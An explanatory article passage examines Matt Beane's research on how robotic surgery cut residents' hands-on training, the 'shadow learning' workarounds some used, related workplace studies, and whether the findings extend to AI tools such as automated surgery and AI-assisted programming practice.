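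Practice outside live operations is easier to arrange. At Colorado's annual course in July 2026, 16 residents practised parts of a hernia repair and a bowel operation on two robots supplied by Intuitive. They worked in pairs for an eight-hour day. If they split the time equally, each had at most about four hours at the console. Durden said the course gave him some of the most uninterrupted console time he'd had.

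It is less clear how much such practice improves live surgery. Van den Eynde and colleagues report that trainees in a randomised trial in robotic heart surgery reached proficiency faster with simulation, and fastest with animal or cadaver tissue. But Bobel and Cleary wrote in 2023 that robotic simulation curricula had not yet been shown to improve operative skill.

As a remedy, Beane helped build Surch, a tool for searching surgical videos and comparing how surgeons carry out a procedure. It could help residents find useful recordings faster, but it doesn't give them time at the controls.

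Hospitals can give trainees more console time by having someone else assist at the bedside. Lazar and Ferzli cite a study in chest surgery in which a dedicated physician assistant significantly increased the time trainees spent operating from the console. One resident in northern England asked for this kind of help. Others there complained that nurses and surgical care practitioners were getting priority for bedside training, which residents need before they can use the console.

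## What did organization scholars take from the study, and does it apply outside surgery?

The main idea organisation scholars took from Beane's study was that learning through real work depends on experts needing help. Lave and Wenger's theory of legitimate peripheral participation explains how newcomers learn once they have a share of the work. Beane's comparison of open and robotic surgery suggests that experts give them that share because they need the help. When a new technology lets an expert work alone, newcomers can stop learning even though the organisation still expects them to learn the old way.

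### When experts stop needing help

Beane wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that training research, hospital policy and senior surgeons all continued to emphasise "see one, do one, teach one." Residents at the hospitals he studied still attended robotic operations and finished their training, so the apprenticeship looked intact on paper.

Newcomers can get practice even when experts don't need their help. In the software records from Cincinnati, senior residents did more than half of a typical robotic operation, although the attendings could have operated alone. Attendings may share the work because they trust a resident or see teaching as part of their job. But practice then depends on their goodwill, and an attending who is short of time can easily stop sharing the work.

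The expert has to need the newcomer's help with the part of the work that the newcomer is there to learn. Other help, such as a resident clearing smoke at the bedside, isn't enough.

Apprenticeship can also fail because the experts don't know the new technique. Kellogg, Myers and colleagues (*Moving Violations*, 2021) followed medical assistants and patient-service representatives at five primary care sites for 20 months as they learned to use new digital tools. Experienced staff could pass on established practices but weren't experts in the tools, so managers picked newer staff to train the others. That solution would not have helped most of Beane's residents, who had expert teachers but couldn't get time at the controls.

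In the summer of 2020, the Organizational Communication and Information Systems division of the Academy of Management, a scholarly association, gave Beane's article its Best Published Paper Award. UC Santa Barbara reported that by that August people had viewed or downloaded the article nearly 50,000 times, and that it ranked in the top 5 per cent of research articles for online attention, as measured by the data company Altmetric. These figures measure interest in the article, not whether other researchers had confirmed its findings.

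### Productive deviance

In his dissertation, Beane treated shadow learning as a kind of productive deviance, meaning rule-bending that people tolerate because it gets better results. He argued that surgeons had relied on productive deviance to bring in new technologies since the early 1800s, and that it is probably most important in the first ten to twenty years after a major technical change. Hospitals began using the da Vinci system around 2000 and Beane finished his dissertation in 2017, so his fieldwork fell within that period. Shadow learning might therefore become less necessary as hospitals adapt their training.

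Beane explained why residents bent the rules by drawing on the American sociologist Robert Merton, who argued in the 1930s that people turn to deviance when they share a goal but cannot reach it by legitimate means. This fits the successful residents well, because they wanted the same competence as everyone else and the approved training didn't provide it. It doesn't explain why most of their peers, who faced the same obstacle, failed to find a way around it. Opportunity may be part of the reason, since a student needs a mentor or a research project to get into a robot lab early.

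Whether the deviance was "productive" depends on whose results count. Shadow learning produced a few skilled robotic surgeons, but Beane also linked it to hyperspecialization and a shortage of experts. The dissertation has stronger evidence of a benefit in its chapter on the badly maintained robot. Beane found that patients did just as well with that robot as with a well-maintained one, and he credited the surgical teams' extra work. He did not make this comparison for shadow learners' patients.

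*Shadow Learning* describes the practices in its abstract as "neither punished nor forbidden." Beane's later warnings about penalties don't contradict this, because they concern what could happen, in surgery or elsewhere, rather than what happened at the hospitals. He explained in the *Harvard Business Review* that middle managers often tolerate such practices as long as nobody openly acknowledges them, so residents could go unpunished and still have good reason to keep quiet.

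The abstract's claim that the practices were not forbidden is harder to accept, because policy required the supervision these residents went without. In a talk for the management site Thinkers50 (2021), Beane said that some shadow learners break the law, though he did not say in which occupations. That description of the practices as not forbidden makes sense if it means that nobody told residents to stop. Beane does not describe a hospital disciplining any resident, so it is unclear how much they risked.

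### Four obstacles and four tactics

In the *Harvard Business Review* article, Beane combined his findings with those of researchers who had studied other workplaces. Callen Anthony had studied an investment bank, and Benjamin Shestakofsky a start-up that matched local labourers with jobs. Shreeharsh Kelkar had studied professors who taught through edX, an online course platform, and Sarah Brayne had studied police in Los Angeles. Beane used these cases to identify four obstacles to learning.

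| Obstacle | In robotic surgery | In other work |
|---|---|---|
| Learners lose work near the limit of their ability | Residents mostly watch | Junior bankers pull reports while senior partners interpret them |
| Experts lose contact with hands-on work | Surgeons at the console can't see the patient's body or the robot | Start-up managers outsource matching and customer support |
| Learners must master old and new methods at once | Residents have too little time for both open and robotic surgery | Professors learn edX's tools while keeping up their classroom teaching |
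| Organisations assume that standard training still works | Hospitals keep "see one, do one, teach one" | Police chiefs expect officers to learn to use crime forecasts on the beat |

The bank is the closest match to surgery. To value companies for mergers and acquisitions, its junior analysts pulled raw reports from systems that gathered financial data from the web, then passed them to senior partners for analysis. This kept inexperienced people from making mistakes in work close to the client and saved the partners from explaining things. But the juniors no longer saw how the partners valued a company.

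One group ignored the emerging practice, and its junior and senior members did the analysis side by side. The work went more slowly and introduced mistakes that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned the whole valuation process. The group also discovered that different software packages sometimes produced valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars, which it might never have noticed if the juniors had only pulled reports.

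The analysts and the residents both got access to difficult work by bending the rules, but in opposite ways. Successful residents looked for operations with less expert supervision, while the analysts worked more closely with their seniors than the bank intended. The bank also still needed its juniors to pull reports, so their help was not entirely optional, but they had lost their part in the analysis, much as a resident at the bedside has lost her part in the surgery.

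Beane's other cases are less like the surgical one. The professors, police officers and start-up managers were already doing their jobs, and no expert had taken over work they were supposed to learn. These cases support the broader point that new technology can disrupt learning at work, but they provide little evidence about what happens when experts stop needing novices.

Beane also described four tactics that shadow learners used:

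- **Seeking struggle.** They looked for hard work with limited help, as the residents did.
- **Tapping frontline know-how.** Some residents bypassed the attending and put technical questions to experienced scrub technicians, who could see the whole operation. Some start-up managers spent time with the contract workers who made the matches.
- **Redesigning roles.** Forecasting software sent police officers to areas where they often made no arrests, so a few chiefs praised them for following its assignments instead.
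- **Curating solutions.** Residents annotated and shared recordings of expert operations, and professors exchanged notes and videos about what had worked on edX.

Beane advised organisations to offer safer versions of these practices rather than copy them uncritically. He suggested, for instance, giving learners chances to struggle in real work and giving good frontline workers a recognised role as coaches. He gave examples of each but did not compare workplaces that adopted these tactics with ones that didn't.

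The list also stretches the term "shadow learning," which in the journal article covered ways of becoming competent on the robot. Under "redesigning roles," Beane included residents who had decided against a career in robotic surgery and minimized their time on the robot, and nurses who quietly avoided open surgery because they preferred robotic work. Both groups were adjusting their jobs to suit themselves, and the residents were avoiding a skill their training was supposed to give them.

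### When senior people have to learn

In *Inverted Apprenticeship*, Beane and Anthony (2024) compared their fieldwork in urological surgery and investment banking to ask how senior people learn a new technology without losing their standing. Seniors are busy solving complex problems with older methods and are responsible for teaching juniors. They also face pressure not to be seen taking basic training, because their position is supposed to reflect their expertise.

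Senior members learned through their juniors. In an "inverted apprenticeship," a senior member rearranges work with junior colleagues to practise the new technology while keeping the senior role. Beane and Anthony identified four ways of doing this, which they called seeking, stalling, leveraging and confronting. All four let seniors protect or improve their position, but the skill they produced varied widely. Most also undermined the learning of the most junior people, whom the seniors were supposed to teach.

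This complicates the idea that experts keep the controls because they don't need help. Some seniors are still learning too, and they may want the same practice as their juniors. The surgeons Green and colleagues interviewed raised a similar difficulty, saying that attendings were still learning to use the robot.

### Does it apply to AI?

Beane's study is evidence of what happens when a tool makes a novice's help optional. Because the da Vinci system makes no surgical decisions, the study can't show how people learn when a machine makes them, or whether they learn to question its mistakes.

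Ars Technica's *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot* (2025) reports that a team at Johns Hopkins University trained an AI to control a da Vinci robot and remove a gallbladder. If hospitals adopted such a system, both attendings and residents could lose practice, a problem Beane's surgical study didn't examine.

Beane argues that different technologies have the same effect on novices. In a talk reported by MIT Sloan, he said that "all forms of automation" let a single expert do more valuable work. He told Thinkers50 that the loss of skills to new technology is as old as civilisation, but that it now happens faster and in more kinds of work. Newer tools also let organisations separate experts from apprentices more precisely.

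Beane developed the argument in his book *The Skill Code* (2024), where he argues that people build skill through challenge (working near the limit of their ability), complexity (dealing with the wider work around their own task) and connection (bonds of trust and respect with other people). In *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology*, adapted from the book, he gives the example of law firms that automate document review. Junior lawyers used to do this work, and they lose contact with senior lawyers when software takes it over. The software does the novice's task, while the surgical robot lets the expert work without an assistant, but in both cases the novice has less reason to be there.

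The warehouses Beane studied after his surgery research were different. Managers there used automation to reduce both the number of times a person had to handle each item and the skill this required. Workers learned less because their own jobs became simpler. To fix this, an organisation would have to make the jobs themselves more demanding, and giving workers more time with an expert might not help much.

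Beane has claimed support from a growing number of settings. In 2021 he spoke of at least 25 studies by other researchers, and IT Revolution's *Expert Discussion with Dr. Matt Beane (Author of The Skill Code)* (2024) mentions 32 contexts, including bomb disposal. In the adaptation, he wrote that technology severs the bond between expert and novice "almost every time," but he did not say how he chose the cases or how many were exceptions. He also has a commercial interest in the problem. According to his profile at UC Santa Barbara, he is co-founder and chief executive of Tacitly, a firm that helps experts and novices build skill using video and other recordings of skilled work.

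Beane's best-known example, Kristen, should also be treated with some care because she seems to be at least partly an illustration. The adaptation sets her operations in Rochester, Minnesota, in 2020, but Beane had already told her story in his 2018 TED talk and had observed surgery at hospitals in the northeast.

Economists have taken up the idea that novices give experts help in exchange for training. Ide cites Beane's 2024 work in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) and thanks him for comments. In Ide's mathematical model, a novice who works beside an expert reaches that expert's level of skill. Novices have no savings and can't borrow against their future earnings, so they can offer only their labour in return. When machines take over more entry-level tasks, the best experts need fewer novices. Some novices then learn from weaker experts and later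 pass on weaker skills.

In the model, this can slow economic growth even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same and novices keep their hands-on practice. But automation can also save experts time on supervision. If it saves enough, the best experts take on more novices and growth speeds up. Beane discusses this possibility less.

Ide's basic model assumes that a novice gets the same access to an expert's knowledge from every routine task done for the expert, though an extension drops this assumption. Beane's residents are a counterexample to that assumption, since many assisted excellent robotic surgeons and learned little, while some of the successful ones sought out less proficient attendings who would let them operate.

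Generative AI can also take practice away from learners who work alone. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, cites Beane's surgical study as a precedent. He follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in users' practice, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections.

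After the release of ChatGPT, users with stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly. A one-standard-deviation increase in these signs was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, roughly 6 per cent of the average gain. Yao found no statistically significant link among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among newer entrants who reached one of these contests, a larger shift towards AI-style practice was associated with somewhat higher team scores.

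Yao suggests that the qualifiers used AI to support their practice, while many others used it as a substitute. But strong programmers solve more problems at the first attempt even without AI, so the signs may partly reflect skill. The study doesn't directly test Beane's claim, because no expert was keeping these learners from the work. They could choose to solve a problem without AI, whereas the residents wanted to operate but the attending held the controls.
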